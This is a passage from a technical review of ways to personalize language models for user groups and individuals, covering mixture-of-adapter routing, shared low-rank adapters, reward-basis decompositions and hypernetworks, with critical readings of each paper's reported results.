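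The group stage had much less effect on other tasks. Citation accuracy fell from 67.4% to 66.3%, then rose to 69.1% in the third stage. Putting a summary of the user's history in the prompt reached 75.6%. For tweets, adding a relevant example from the user's history to the prompt also beat PROPER. A developer should probably try these prompts first, since they don't require an adapter for each user.

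PROPER seems more useful for people with little data, and in LaMP the most active 10% of users supply 85% of the data. For the 100 least active users, PROPER's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.303 stars, compared with 0.327 for OPPU.

The personal adapters take up most of the storage, with 552 million parameters for 100 users. The group experts add 91 million parameters regardless of the number of users. Training the personal stage took 180 minutes for 100 users, compared with 146 minutes for OPPU. Training the group stage took another 146 minutes.

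### CuMA: does one model collapse to an average culture?

CuMA routes by a description of the user, so its groups are sets of people with shared demographics. In *CUMA*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) first argue against sharing parameters. They claim that when cultures hold conflicting values, a single model converges on an average that represents nobody, which they call mean collapse.

The proof fits one bell curve to two separate groups. The best fit is centred between them, where few people's views lie. If the groups are the same size and their centres are six standard deviations apart, a view at the midpoint is only about 2% as common as a view at either centre.

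The proof may have little bearing on language models, which assign a separate probability to each possible answer. A model can learn that half the population says 1 and half says 10 without ever answering 5. The prompts in these experiments also describe the user, so one shared set of weights could learn to answer 1 for one profile and 10 for another.

CuMA gives this description to the router as well. A separate language model turns a phrase such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand" into 1,024 numbers. The router uses these numbers and the token's representation to pick two of eight experts. MixLoRA and HydraLoRA, designed for many tasks, route by the token's representation alone.

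Sun and colleagues used 500,000 examples from WorldValuesBench, a dataset based on the World Values Survey that covers 65 countries. The models learned from real survey answers, not preference pairs. Accuracy is the share of questions where the model picked the person's answer. Distance is the Wasserstein distance between predicted and actual answers, so lower is better.

| Method | Trained parameters | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: distance | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: distance |
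|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile in the prompt, no training | 0 | 37.1% | 0.311 | 34.9% | 0.286 |
| Full training | 100% | 45.3% | 0.221 | 45.5% | 0.223 |
| One rank-64 LoRA adapter | 0.37% | 34.3% | 0.254 | 40.1% | 0.270 |
| MixLoRA | 3.01% | 45.2% | 0.244 | 43.5% | 0.290 |
| HydraLoRA | 2.31% | 46.5% | 0.235 | 45.4% | 0.279 |
| CuMA, rank 8 | 1.53% | 48.9% | 0.190 | 49.0% | 0.198 |
| CuMA, rank 64 | 4.15% | 50.5% | 0.187 | 50.6% | 0.188 |

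Full training was far more accurate than prompting, and its distance was lower than that of both content-routed mixtures on both base models, so these results don't show that it collapsed. If sharing every parameter forced the model to average the groups' preferences, separate experts should have had a clear advantage here.

The single LoRA adapter did much worse, but it was probably undertrained. On Llama, it was less accurate than the untrained model with the same profile in its prompt. Sun and colleagues give a learning rate of 0.000005 for Llama. LoRA needs a higher rate than full training, so if they also used this rate for the LoRA baseline, the adapter may have barely learned. LoRA did better on Qwen, where the stated rate is four times higher.

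Sun and colleagues' direct evidence for mean collapse is that models such as LoRA were less certain of their answers than CuMA, with a prediction entropy of about 1.38 compared with 1.17. Assuming natural logarithms, this is like spreading the probability evenly over 4.0 answers instead of 3.2. But a model can be uncertain about each person's answer without giving everyone the same answer. Showing mean collapse would require comparing the model's answers for two countries and finding that they differ less than the countries' real answers do.

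### Did demographic routing beat routing by content?

CuMA beat MixLoRA and HydraLoRA on accuracy and distance with both base models, even at rank 8, where it trained fewer parameters than either. On Qwen, removing the router's demographic input reduced CuMA's accuracy from 50.6% to 47.1% and raised its distance from 0.188 to 0.197. HydraLoRA's figures were 45.4% and 0.279. So the demographic input accounts for about two-thirds of CuMA's lead over HydraLoRA in accuracy, but only a tenth of its lead in distance.

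Load balancing had a much larger effect on distance. When Sun and colleagues removed the balancing loss as well as the demographic input, distance rose from 0.197 to 0.266. In another test, they removed the profile from the prompt but still gave it to the router, and accuracy fell to 44.3%. The router's copy of the profile therefore supplements the one in the prompt but can't replace it.

Separating the experts also seems to help. With all eight active for every token, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 48.1%. When different demographic groups asked the same question, the router's choices of experts for them overlapped by 76.4% on maths problems and 18.2% on survey questions. Choosing two experts at random for each group would give an average overlap of 25%, so the 18.2% alone isn't strong evidence that the router has learned cultural differences. The overlap on maths is more informative, because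 it shows that groups can share experts when culture hardly matters.

CuMA performed well on new combinations of age, gender and education, with 48.1% accuracy, while HydraLoRA's accuracy fell from 45.4% to 36.2%. The training data included other people from the same countries, so this doesn't test CuMA on an unfamiliar culture.

Sun and colleagues also trained on preference pairs from Community Alignment and PRISM. After DPO on Qwen, GPT-4o preferred CuMA's answers to the base model's in 77.5% of comparisons on Community Alignment, compared with 71.5% for HydraLoRA and 66.8% for full training. On PRISM, the corresponding rates were 74.5%, 68.5% and 63.5%.

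GPT-4o judged which answer suited the user's profile, and its verdicts matched real people's choices 83.3% of the time on Community Alignment and 89.8% on PRISM. A judge that works from profiles might still favour stereotypes. Five researchers checked 100 examples from models trained with GRPO and preferred CuMA's answer to the base model's in 74% of them, compared with 68% for HydraLoRA. That difference could easily be chance. The researchers judged the answers against survey profiles of each culture, so their check didn't test what members of those cultures wanted.

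Some of the published baselines look like copying errors and need checking. On Community Alignment, LoRA has the same accuracy (38.53%) and the same macro-F1 for both Llama and Qwen. The figures for DoRA, a variant of LoRA, also match across the two models.

Routing also slows the model down. On Qwen, with one request at a time, LoRA produced 44.2 tokens a second and CuMA at rank 8 produced 34.8. The wait for the first token rose from 46 to 125 milliseconds.

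### Are separate experts redundant?

The Unified LoRA paper argues that separate experts are often redundant. If so, one shared adapter could work about as well. ReMix reports a contrary result, scoring 64.22 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 59.21 for an alternative with the same adapter size. Both papers tested tasks, which conflict less directly than preference groups do, so experts that are redundant for tasks could still be useful for preferences.

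PMoL gives the sceptics some support, since its experts barely improved harmlessness until Liu and colleagues added a loss to separate them. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with PROPER. With an ordinary router, the distributions of weights for different experts overlapped heavily, which suggested that the experts were learning the same things. The distributions formed five distinct peaks when Zhang and colleagues added user information and the separation loss.

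CuMA comes closest to a comparison at equal adapter size. Its eight rank-8 experts have about as many parameters as the single rank-64 LoRA adapter, although its routers add about 1% of the base model's size. The experts reached 48.9% accuracy on Llama, compared with 34.3% for the single adapter, but the single adapter was probably undertrained. Full training updated far more parameters than CuMA but reached only about 45%, so size alone can't explain CuMA's lead. The router's extra information about the user probably explains some of it, and better tuning may explain the rest.

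## How much data do groups save by sharing parameters?

A router lets groups share whole adapters. Groups can also share part of a single adapter, mainly to reduce the data they need.

Suppose 19 communities supply 10,000 preference pairs each, one more supplies 300, and each community has its own adapter. The smallest community's adapter has to learn from just 300 pairs both what nearly everyone wants, such as relevant and readable answers, and what is particular to that community. It could learn most of what the communities have in common from the other 190,000 pairs, but it isn't trained on them.

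### One shared matrix and one private matrix

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, deal with this by splitting the adapter in two. In their method, P-ShareLoRA, the "groups" are individual raters, and each one gets a reward model. Group i's change to a weight matrix is

BWᵢ,

where B has d₁ rows and k columns, and Wᵢ has k rows and d₂ columns. Wᵢ takes the place of LoRA's A, and k is the rank. Every group uses the same B but has its own Wᵢ.

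Because all groups share B, they can change the layer's output only in the same k directions, but they can differ in what triggers each change. For example, if one direction raises an answer's score, one group's Wᵢ could trigger it for blunt answers and another's for tactful ones.

Training uses the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Each preference pair updates only the shared matrix B and the private matrix Wᵢ of the group it came from, so B is trained on every group's pairs. P-ShareLoRA then trains a separate policy for each group with PPO, so it reduces the data a group needs but not the number of policies. A developer could probably use DPO to train adapters of the same form directly on the policy, since the form BWᵢ is not specific to reward models.

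Some earlier methods, including HydraLoRA, share A instead, because trained A matrices tend to resemble each other more than B matrices do. Liu and colleagues tried both, and sharing B gave higher accuracy for every rater on both of their models. This is possibly because people notice different things in an answer, while a shared A would make every group's adapter respond to the same k features of the text.

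### How much less there is to learn

Liu and colleagues compare designs by how many different reward functions each can express at a given precision. The logarithm of that number grows roughly with the number of free parameters, and so does the number of preference pairs that their guarantees require. For N groups and one weight matrix, leaving out logarithmic factors, the terms are:

- N·d₁·d₂ for full training, because every group learns every entry of its own matrix
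- N·k(d₁ + d₂) for separate adapters, because every group learns its own two thin matrices
- k(d₁ + N·d₂) for a shared B, because the groups learn one B together and each learns its own Wᵢ

With 20 groups, rank 16 and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this gives:

| Design | Term for 20 groups | Term per group |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 335.5 million | 16.8 million |
| Separate adapters | 2.62 million | 131,072 |
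| Shared B | 1.38 million | 68,813 |

Most of the reduction comes from low rank. Replacing full training with separate adapters cuts the term by a factor of 128, and sharing B then cuts it by a factor of only 1.9. If the number of pairs a group needs is proportional to this term, 20 groups that share B would need about 5,250 pairs each to match separate adapters trained on 10,000 pairs each.

For a square matrix, sharing parameters saves at most half the data, however many groups there are, because each group must still learn its own Wᵢ, which is as large as the shared B.

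Other matrix shapes give different savings. In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, two of the MLP matrices map 4,096 inputs to 14,336 outputs. Their B is much larger than their Wᵢ, so sharing B among 20 groups cuts the term by a factor of 3.8. The third MLP matrix has the opposite shape, so sharing cuts its term by a factor of less than 1.3. Over all seven large matrices in a layer, sharing again saves about half.

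Groups can save much more data by making the private part smaller. Liu and colleagues compare their result with the method of Park and colleagues (2024), in which all groups share one representation of the text and each has only a linear head, a list of k weights that turns the representation into a score. Here d₂ = 1, so the term becomes k(d₁ + N). With the same N, k and d₁, that is 65,856, compared with 1.31 million if each group learned its own representation and head. The saving is about twentyfold because each group's private part has only 16 numbers. By the same calculation, about 500 pairs per group would do as well as 10,000 without sharing.

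LoRe also gives each user a few weights on reward directions that all users share (*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, 2026). A LoRA adapter could save nearly as much if the groups shared both thin matrices and each group had only its own 16 by 16 matrix between the two, similar to the one PARM uses for preference weights. The term would then be about 136,000, a nineteenth of what it is with separate adapters.

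LatentPersonal, the method in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026), also avoids training independent adapters. It trains one set of LoRA matrices for all users and infers a compact representation of each user from a few interactions. It then combines the two to produce that user's update to the language model.

All these savings are calculated from upper bounds on the data each design needs, and a design can need far less than its bound. The bounds also contain unknown constants, so the ratio of two bounds may not equal the ratio of the data the two designs actually need.

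The absolute sample sizes in these bounds are clearly too high. In the experiment described below, a separate adapter for one rater on Llama-3 8B has about 13.6 million parameters, and training it on 5,373 pairs would be hopeless if each parameter needed its own example. The pretrained model already represents most of what matters in an answer, which the bounds barely reflect.

### What the shared directions leave out

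Sharing also restricts each group's reward model to changes within the k shared directions. If a group needs a change outside them, its reward model can't learn it, however many pairs the group supplies.

Liu and colleagues prove a bound on each group's shortfall. This is the difference in expected reward, under group i's true preferences, between a target policy, such as the best possible one, and the policy the method produces. With n pairs per group, the bound has the form

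shortfall ≤ c · √( C/(N·n·ν) + (k·d₂ + log(N/δ))/n + (1/ν)·√(T/N) + bᵢ ).

It holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and c is an unknown constant. The four terms under the square root have different causes:

- C is the complexity of the shared design, roughly k(d₁ + N·d₂), and its term covers errors in learning the shared directions. It is smaller when ν is large, meaning that even the least important shared direction matters a lot across the groups.
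- The term with k·d₂ covers errors in learning the group's private matrix. It depends on the group's own n pairs, and adding more groups doesn't reduce it.
- T is the total size of the changes, across all groups, that k shared directions can't express. It appears in every group's bound because these changes can distort the estimate of B.
- bᵢ is the part of T that belongs to group i.

Only the terms with C and k·d₂ shrink as n grows. If T and bᵢ are zero, quadrupling the number of pairs halves the bound; otherwise, the bound levels off above zero.

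The harm from sharing parameters can fall entirely on one group. Suppose the rank is 1 and 20 groups each need a change of size 1. Nineteen need it in the same output direction, and the last needs it in a perpendicular direction. The best shared B points in the majority's direction, so the 19 groups get everything they need and their bᵢ is 0, while the last group gets no useful change and its bᵢ is 1.

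The average result looks good because the shared direction captures 95% of the total squared change. The unusual group's loss adds only 0.05 to the average over 20 groups. Liu and colleagues' comparison of sample sizes concerns this average, so it doesn't guarantee a good result for any particular group.

The unusual group would determine the single direction only if it needed a change more than √19 ≈ 4.4 times as large as every other group's. The threshold is higher if the group supplies fewer pairs, because the training objective sums the loss over all pairs. A group with a tenth as many pairs has about a tenth of the influence on B, so if the loss is roughly quadratic, the group would need a change about 14 times as large.

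Raising the rank to 2 removes the unusual group's bias but saves no data on the part of its preferences that makes it unusual. B now has room for the group's direction, so the group's bᵢ falls to 0. But no other group needs that direction, so B has to learn it from the unusual group's pairs alone, as a separate adapter would. In the bound, N·ν falls from 19 to 1, which cancels the benefit of pooling 20 groups' data.

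A higher rank also adds parameters for every group. Twenty separate rank-16 adapters can use up to 320 directions in one matrix, while a shared rank-16 B has 16. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the shared design has as many parameters as the separate adapters at a rank of about 30. Sharing B therefore saves parameters only if roughly 30 directions or fewer can serve the groups as well as those 320. This is plausible for groups that disagree about only a few things, but less so for 20 communities with unrelated concerns.

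These results suggest that a group with few pairs should usually share parameters, but one with many may do better with its own adapter. Sharing reduces the error due to limited data, which shrinks as the group provides more pairs, but adds a bias that stays the same size. The more unusual the group is, the fewer pairs it needs before a separate adapter becomes the better choice. That number can't be calculated because the constants are unknown, so a developer would have to compare both designs on judgements held out from training.

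The proof relies on the convenient assumptions that the reward model can represent the true preferences, that rewards change smoothly with the parameters, and that there is enough data to estimate the difference between any two candidate reward functions. Liu and colleagues choose the theorem's policy cautiously, so that it does well under the worst reward function that is still consistent with the data.

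### Five people judging summaries

Liu and colleagues tested P-ShareLoRA on the Reddit TL;DR dataset, in which people compare summaries of Reddit posts. They used five raters and cut each one's data to the size of the smallest set, leaving 5,373 training pairs and 1,238 held-out pairs per rater. They then measured the share of held-out pairs for which a rater's reward model scored the preferred summary higher.

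| Reward model built on | P-ShareLoRA | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 74.65% | 73.25% |
| GPT-J 6B | 66.93% | 66.13% |

P-ShareLoRA got about 87 more of the 6,190 held-out pairs right on Llama and about 50 more on GPT-J. If the scores are independent, each gap has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. The uncertainty is probably smaller, because both methods were tested on the same pairs, but the GPT-J result in particular could easily be chance. The choice of version also favours P-ShareLoRA a little, because Liu and colleagues tried three and a different one did best on each model.

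They don't name the earlier method behind these figures. It is probably Park and colleagues' shared representation, the only previously published method among the baselines. If so, the comparison provides little evidence about the twentyfold saving, because Liu and colleagues' implementation freezes the first 70% of the model's layers and gives each rater a private version of the rest, which is far more than a single linear head.

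The more useful comparison is with a separate adapter for each rater and with one adapter trained on all five. On Llama, the P-ShareLoRA versions beat both for most raters, and the strongest version reached 78.0% for one rater. With 1,238 test pairs per rater, each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so it's hard to tell whether some raters gained less because of unusual tastes or noise.

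It's also unclear whether sharing B caused the improvement. The three versions differ in how they start:

- Standard initialization starts B at zero and each rater's private matrix at random values.
- The warm-up version trains one adapter on everybody's pairs for 0.3 passes through the data, then gives each rater a private matrix for the other 2.7.
- The global version trains one adapter on everybody's pairs for two passes, then personalizes it for one.

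Only the warm-up and global versions, which begin with pooled training, beat the baselines on average on both models. Liu and colleagues don't test pooled training followed by a completely separate copy of the adapter, B included, for each rater. Their separate adapters start from scratch. Some or all of the gain may therefore come from learning the common preferences first, which doesn't require a permanently shared matrix.

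The separate adapters may also have been undertrained. Three passes over 5,373 pairs in batches of 128 give each one about 126 updates, compared with about 630 for the pooled adapter. Every method except the global version used a peak learning rate of 0.00005. Thinking Machines' experiments suggest that smaller batches and a separately tuned learning rate could have helped. All the adapters changed only the query and key matrices in attention, where adapters performed relatively poorly in those experiments.

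Judging by parameter counts, this experiment should show only a modest effect. On the matrices that Liu and colleagues adapted in Llama, five separate rank-32 adapters have 68 million parameters, and five adapters with a shared B have 47 million. Sharing therefore saves 31% of the parameters, less than the half possible with many groups and square matrices. Sharing should also help more when data is scarcer, and over 5,000 judgements is a lot to collect from one person.

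The experiment measures how much accuracy sharing adds with a fixed amount of data, so it doesn't show how much data sharing saves. To measure that, a developer could train separate and shared adapters on 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 pairs per group. If shared adapters trained on 1,000 pairs matched separate ones trained on 3,000, sharing would have saved two-thirds of the data at that level of accuracy. The developer should also check the saving for each group, because an average could hide the bias described above.

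P-ShareLoRA probably helps a little, but I would not rely on this experiment as evidence that it halves the data a group needs. The results cover only reward models, so we also don't know whether a policy trained on the slightly better scores would write answers that the raters noticeably prefer.

### Small groups and unusual groups

How much a small group gains from sharing depends on how unusual its preferences are. If 300 people want much the same as everyone else, the shared directions already suit them, and their few preference pairs are needed only to set the group's private parameters. Sharing helps much less if a group of the same size wants something that no other group wants. An experiment that varies only the number of pairs per group would not show this difference.

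*PAFO* (2026), on fairness in personalized reward models, defines minorities in two ways, by how unusual their preferences are and by their size. In tests with simulated users, it measures how often other users agree with each user's preference pairs, and calls the 15% with the least agreement the minority. In another test, the minorities are three preference types, labelled entertainment, literature and normal, with 5% of the users each, while business has 25% and academy 60%. Both set-ups are useful for testing a shared basis, but only the agreement measure directly identifies the users whom the bias is most likely to harm.

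Scarce data is also a problem for MaxMin-RLHF, which trains one policy for the worst-served group but needs a separate reward model for each group. If a small group's reward model is inaccurate, the policy may be trained toward preferences the group doesn't hold. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz identify poor performance as a key limitation of MaxMin-RLHF and propose a shared representation to address it. In principle, this lets larger groups' judgements improve a small group's reward model while the policy still aims to help whichever group is worst off. But if the small group is also unusual, the shared representation may leave out the preferences that the method is meant to protect.

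## Can a new group be added from a few examples?

The groups discussed so far all supplied their judgements before training. Other groups will arrive afterwards, and they may have only ten or twenty preference pairs each. An adapter trained on so few pairs would probably memorize the wording of the answers instead of learning what the group likes. The methods in this section do most of the learning beforehand, using other people's judgements, so that little is left to learn about the new group.

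In most of this research, the "group" is a single person. A developer could treat a community the same way by pooling its members' preference pairs.

### Fitting a few weights

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learn a shared basis of K reward directions from existing users. A frozen reward model turns a prompt x and an answer y into a list of d numbers, e(x, y). User u's reward is then

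r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀVw_u.

V has d rows and K columns. Each column is a reward direction that gives every answer a score, and the K weights in w_u determine how much each score counts for this user. As with λ, the weights can't be negative and must sum to one. LoRe learns its reward directions from people's choices, whereas λ applies to objectives that a developer has listed.

During training, LoRe fits V and everyone's weights together using the Bradley–Terry loss. When a newcomer arrives, it freezes V and fits only the newcomer's weights. With d = 4,096 and K = 10, the shared directions in V contain 40,960 numbers, and each newcomer adds ten.

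Suppose K is 3 and the directions roughly measure conciseness, warmth and formality, though learned directions often have no such clear meaning. A new community supplies four preference pairs. For each pair, the table gives the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score in each direction, then the overall reward gap under two sets of weights.

| Pair | Conciseness | Warmth | Formality | Gap, equal weights | Gap, fitted weights |
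|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1.00 |

The weights that minimize the loss are about (0.66, 0.34, 0). They reduce the total loss from 2.34 to 1.48 and give the preferred answer the higher score in every pair. If a new answer scores 1 higher than its rival on conciseness but 1 lower on warmth, its total score is 0.32 higher, so the model predicts that the community will prefer it 58% of the time.

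With so little data, a single pair can change the weights a lot. Without pair 3, the best weights would be (1, 0, 0), and the model would ignore warmth.

This community also seems to dislike formality, but LoRe's weights can't be negative, so the lowest weight it can give formality is zero. A weight of −0.5 on formality, with the other two unchanged, would raise the gap to 1.48 for pair 2 and 2.00 for pair 4.

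### Ideal answers and uncertain weights

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe each person as a weighted mixture of K prototype preferences. PAL has two variants:

- PAL-A represents each prototype as a point in a shared space. A person's mixture of these points is their ideal answer, and answers score higher the closer they are to it. This suits tastes with a best amount. Someone whose ideal length is 100 words prefers 90 words to either 60 or 200, whereas a reward direction for length would always favour longer answers or always favour shorter ones.
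- PAL-B lets the ideal depend on the prompt, so a person could want short answers about cooking and long ones about law. Bose and colleagues point out that this variant is a special case of a weighted reward basis.

Chen and colleagues tested PAL-B with two prototypes on the Reddit TL;DR summaries. Given ten pairs from each newcomer, it predicted 91.6% of their other choices, compared with 92.8% for people in the training data. A personalized version of DPO predicted 91.0% of choices for people in its training data but only 55.3% for newcomers.

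This version of the dataset uses real summaries but replaces the raters' own preferences with artificial ones, so that a majority prefers longer summaries and a minority prefers shorter ones. PAL therefore only had to identify which of two opposite groups each newcomer belonged to. If people follow their group's preference 90% of the time, someone in the majority is 729 times as likely as someone in the minority to choose the longer summary three times out of three.

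Neither LoRe nor PAL records how certain it is about a newcomer's weights. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, add this information. Their method, VRF, finds the weights without any training on the newcomer:

1. An encoder turns each of the newcomer's preference pairs into a bell curve in a shared space. The centre represents the taste the pair suggests, and the width represents the uncertainty.
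2. VRF combines the curves into one, giving narrower curves more influence.
3. Each of the K reward directions has its own learned bell curve. The closer it is to the newcomer's in position and width, the more weight that direction gets.

In one dimension, suppose two pairs have centres of 1 and 3 and variances of 1 and 4. The combined centre is (1/1 + 3/4)/(1/1 + 1/4) = 1.4, and the combined variance is 1/(1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8. The variance would still be 0.8 if the second centre were 30 instead of 3. VRF's estimate therefore becomes more certain as pairs accumulate, even if the pairs suggest very different tastes.

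VRF also makes less confident predictions when the reward directions give different gaps for a pair of answers. Suppose a person gives equal weight to two directions, one with a gap of 3 and the other with a gap of −1. The average gap of 1 would normally mean a 73% chance of preferring the first answer. VRF shrinks the gap to about 0.62 because the two directions differ, which lowers the chance to 65%.

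On the PRISM dataset, VRF's predicted probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 2.7 percentage points on average, compared with 8.4 points for a single pooled reward model.

### Accuracy for real and simulated people

Lee and colleagues compared these methods using the same small language model (0.6 billion parameters). Each cell gives the accuracy for people in the training data, then for newcomers.

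| Dataset | Pairs per newcomer | One pooled reward model | PAL | LoRe | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | 9 | 90.3% / 90.5% | 88.8% / 89.3% | 89.4% / 88.6% | 95.6% / 95.1% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 50 | 61.5% / 60.4% | 61.7% / 60.6% | 62.3% / 61.0% | 63.3% / 62.4% |
| PRISM | about 10 | 60.0% / 60.2% | 60.8% / 60.8% | 60.4% / 59.7% | 62.1% / 61.6% |

PersonalLLM simulates each user as a random weighting of ten existing reward models, and the user prefers whichever answer gets the highest weighted score. Every simulated user's reward is therefore an exact weighted sum of shared rewards, as LoRe and VRF assume, but real people's preferences may not have this structure.

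PRISM contains choices from real people, and this version of TL;DR uses its raters' own judgements, unlike the version used to test PAL. For newcomers, VRF beat the pooled model by 4.6 points on PersonalLLM but by only 2.0 on TL;DR and 1.4 on PRISM. PAL and LoRe were within a point of the pooled model for newcomers on both TL;DR and PRISM.

LoRe's original results were much better. Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% accuracy for newcomers on PRISM, from only about four examples each, compared with 61.0% for the pooled model. But *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* reports a formatting error in LoRe's released code. The code stored the rejected answer as a list, which left brackets and quotation marks around it, so a model could identify the preferred answer without learning anything about preferences. Correcting the error reduced accuracy on new pairs from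 about 98% to 59%, roughly the same as an existing reward model without further training. Bose and colleagues confirmed privately that the error had affected their published figures.

### Do personal weights predict real people's choices?

If a personalized method beats a pooled model, the improvement may come from learning a better general reward rather than from the personal weights.

*Reward Basis Decomposition* (RBD) separates the two by writing each person's weights as

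w_u = w̄ + δ_u.

The common part, w̄, is the same for everyone, and δ_u is how much person u differs from it. Setting every δ_u to zero and measuring accuracy again shows how much the personal parts contribute. RBD also allows negative weights. It penalizes large common rewards and large personal differences, and these penalties make it harder to memorize the training pairs.

On 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each, RBD was 3.0 points more accurate than an existing reward model, whereas LoRe was 3.2 points less accurate. But setting RBD's personal parts to zero changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so the whole gain came from learning what these people had in common.

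Adapting to newcomers didn't help either. The researchers trained the common part on 140 people, then fitted δ_u for 60 others:

| Pairs from each newcomer | Common part only | With a fitted personal part |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The fitted weights were slightly worse at every size, though most of these differences are small enough to be chance.

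RBD also found no reliable gain from personalization on PRISM. To test whether it could detect one, the researchers split people into two groups and added opposite artificial preferences to the real PRISM answers. With 15 pairs per person, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. So RBD would probably have detected strong differences between people in the real data if its frozen reward model represented them.

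It could have missed weaker differences, or differences that the frozen model doesn't represent. Training a model to score answers by general preference does little to make it keep information about qualities people disagree on. VRF trains its whole model, which may be why it did better. However, Lee and colleagues didn't check whether a newcomer's own weights worked better for that person than someone else's, so VRF's small gain on real people could also have come from a better general reward.

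A community might be easier to adapt to than a person. It can supply far more pairs, and pooling them averages out individual quirks, which could reveal a modest difference that 50 pairs from one person would not. More data may not help, though, since RBD's personal weights didn't improve accuracy even for people with at least 250 pairs.

### Reward experts that people can read

Training the reward parts to be more distinct could also make them easier to recombine. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) trains 20 small reward experts with a router that takes the prompt as input. Extra losses encourage the router to use few experts for each prompt, spread prompts across all the experts, and make the experts' scores less alike. The experts specialize in recognizable kinds of request, such as summarizing a text or solving a competition maths problem.

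Wang and colleagues froze the experts and adjusted only the router, using 50 examples of a new preference. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points, to 72.1%. Without the extra losses, it rose by 9.6 points, to 53.5%.

The groups here are seven attributes an answer should have, such as humour or scientific rigour. Some of these preferences are nearly the reverse of the general one, which makes them easier to detect than most differences between people. The model's initial accuracy on humour was about 30%, so reversing every prediction would have given about 70%. On PersonalLLM's simulated users, adjusting the router improved accuracy by only 2.5 points.

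### From a reward to an answer

A personal reward compares answers but doesn't write them, so the developer still has to use it to change what the language model writes.

The simplest way is to generate several answers and return the one with the highest reward, which requires no further training. With eight samples, the system writes seven extra answers for every request and scores all eight. Scoring can take little compute, since LoRe's frozen reward model processes each answer once and applying any group's weights then takes only a few thousand multiplications.

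Choosing among samples works only if the model sometimes writes what the group wants. If 10% of its answers suit the group, the chance that at least one of eight does is 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%. If only 1% do, the chance is about 8%. Lee and colleagues got more varied answers by asking GPT-5 mini to write in eight styles, which they derived from VRF's reward directions. They compared each method's choice with the pooled reward model's, and VRF had the highest relative win rate. GPT-5.1 judged the choices from people's profiles, so this doesn't show that the people themselves preferred VRF's choices.

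The reward can also steer the model while it writes. PARM, discussed earlier, does this with a second model that scores each possible next token. The developer would have to train such a model, because a reward for complete answers may be unreliable on half-finished ones.

Bose and colleagues suggest another way to steer. They use DPO to learn K policies instead of K reward directions. For a newcomer, they freeze the policies and fit only the weights w. Given fixed weights, the best policy for the combined reward is

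π(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x)^w₁ × … × π_K(y | x)^w_K.

Each policy could be an adapter on the same base model. This formula describes complete answers, so applying it at each token is only an approximation. Token-by-token use also requires a pass through the model for each adapter with a nonzero weight, so K = 3 can take about three times the usual computation.

LoRe's weights have the same form as λ, so a developer could instead train one adapter for each reward direction and merge them using the newcomer's weights. Merged adapters take no extra compute to run, so this would probably be the most efficient option if merging worked well, but Bose and colleagues didn't test it. RBD's negative weights would require extrapolation.

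Training a new adapter against a new group's reward is the most resource-intensive way to add that group. Wang and colleagues did this with GRPO for two attributes. A policy trained with the adapted creativity reward won 53.0% of comparisons against one trained with the original reward and lost 45.5%. For scientific rigour, the rates were 52.0% and 44.5%. These gains are modest compared with the large improvement in reward accuracy.

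| Method | Work for each newcomer | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among eight samples | Fit K weights | Write seven more answers and score all eight |
| Steer during generation | Fit K weights | Run a reward model or several adapters at every token |
| Merge K existing adapters | Fit K weights and merge | None |
| Train another adapter | Fit K weights, then run reinforcement learning | Little or none |

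Which method uses the least compute depends on how many requests a group makes. LambdaMix generated 32,000 answers during its training run. A group that always chooses among eight samples would generate that many extra answers after about 4,600 requests. Training also uses compute to update the adapter, so a new adapter starts to save compute somewhat later than that. Sampling makes more sense for a small or occasional group until it has enough traffic to justify its own adapter.

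### Writing an adapter in one pass

A hypernetwork is a network that generates the parameters of another network. It can generate an adapter for a new group without a reward model or a separate training run.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, call their version Profile-to-PEFT. PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The system generates an adapter in three steps:

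1. The base model summarizes a person's past writing and choices. The system adds the past items most relevant to the current request.
2. A frozen encoder turns this profile into a list of numbers.
3. The hypernetwork combines those numbers with a code for each place in the model that needs an adapter. It then writes the matrices A and B for that place.

During training, Tan and colleagues attach the generated adapter to the frozen base model and measure how well the adapted model predicts the same person's later writing and choices. They use the error to update the hypernetwork. After training on many people, the hypernetwork can generate an adapter for someone who was not in the training data.

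The experiments tested rank-8 adapters on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Most of the tasks came from LaMP, the personalization benchmark used to test PROPER. The table compares the hypernetwork with prompts and with OPPU's separately trained adapters. ROUGE-L measures how closely a generated text matches what the person wrote.

| | Profile in the prompt | Full history in the prompt | One trained adapter per user | Profile-to-PEFT |
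|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 56.5% | 57.5% | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| Text generation, ROUGE-L | 0.214 | 0.224 | 0.221 | 0.244 |
| The same without tweets | 0.192 | 0.198 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| Time per request | 67 ms | 462 ms | 36 ms | 40 ms |

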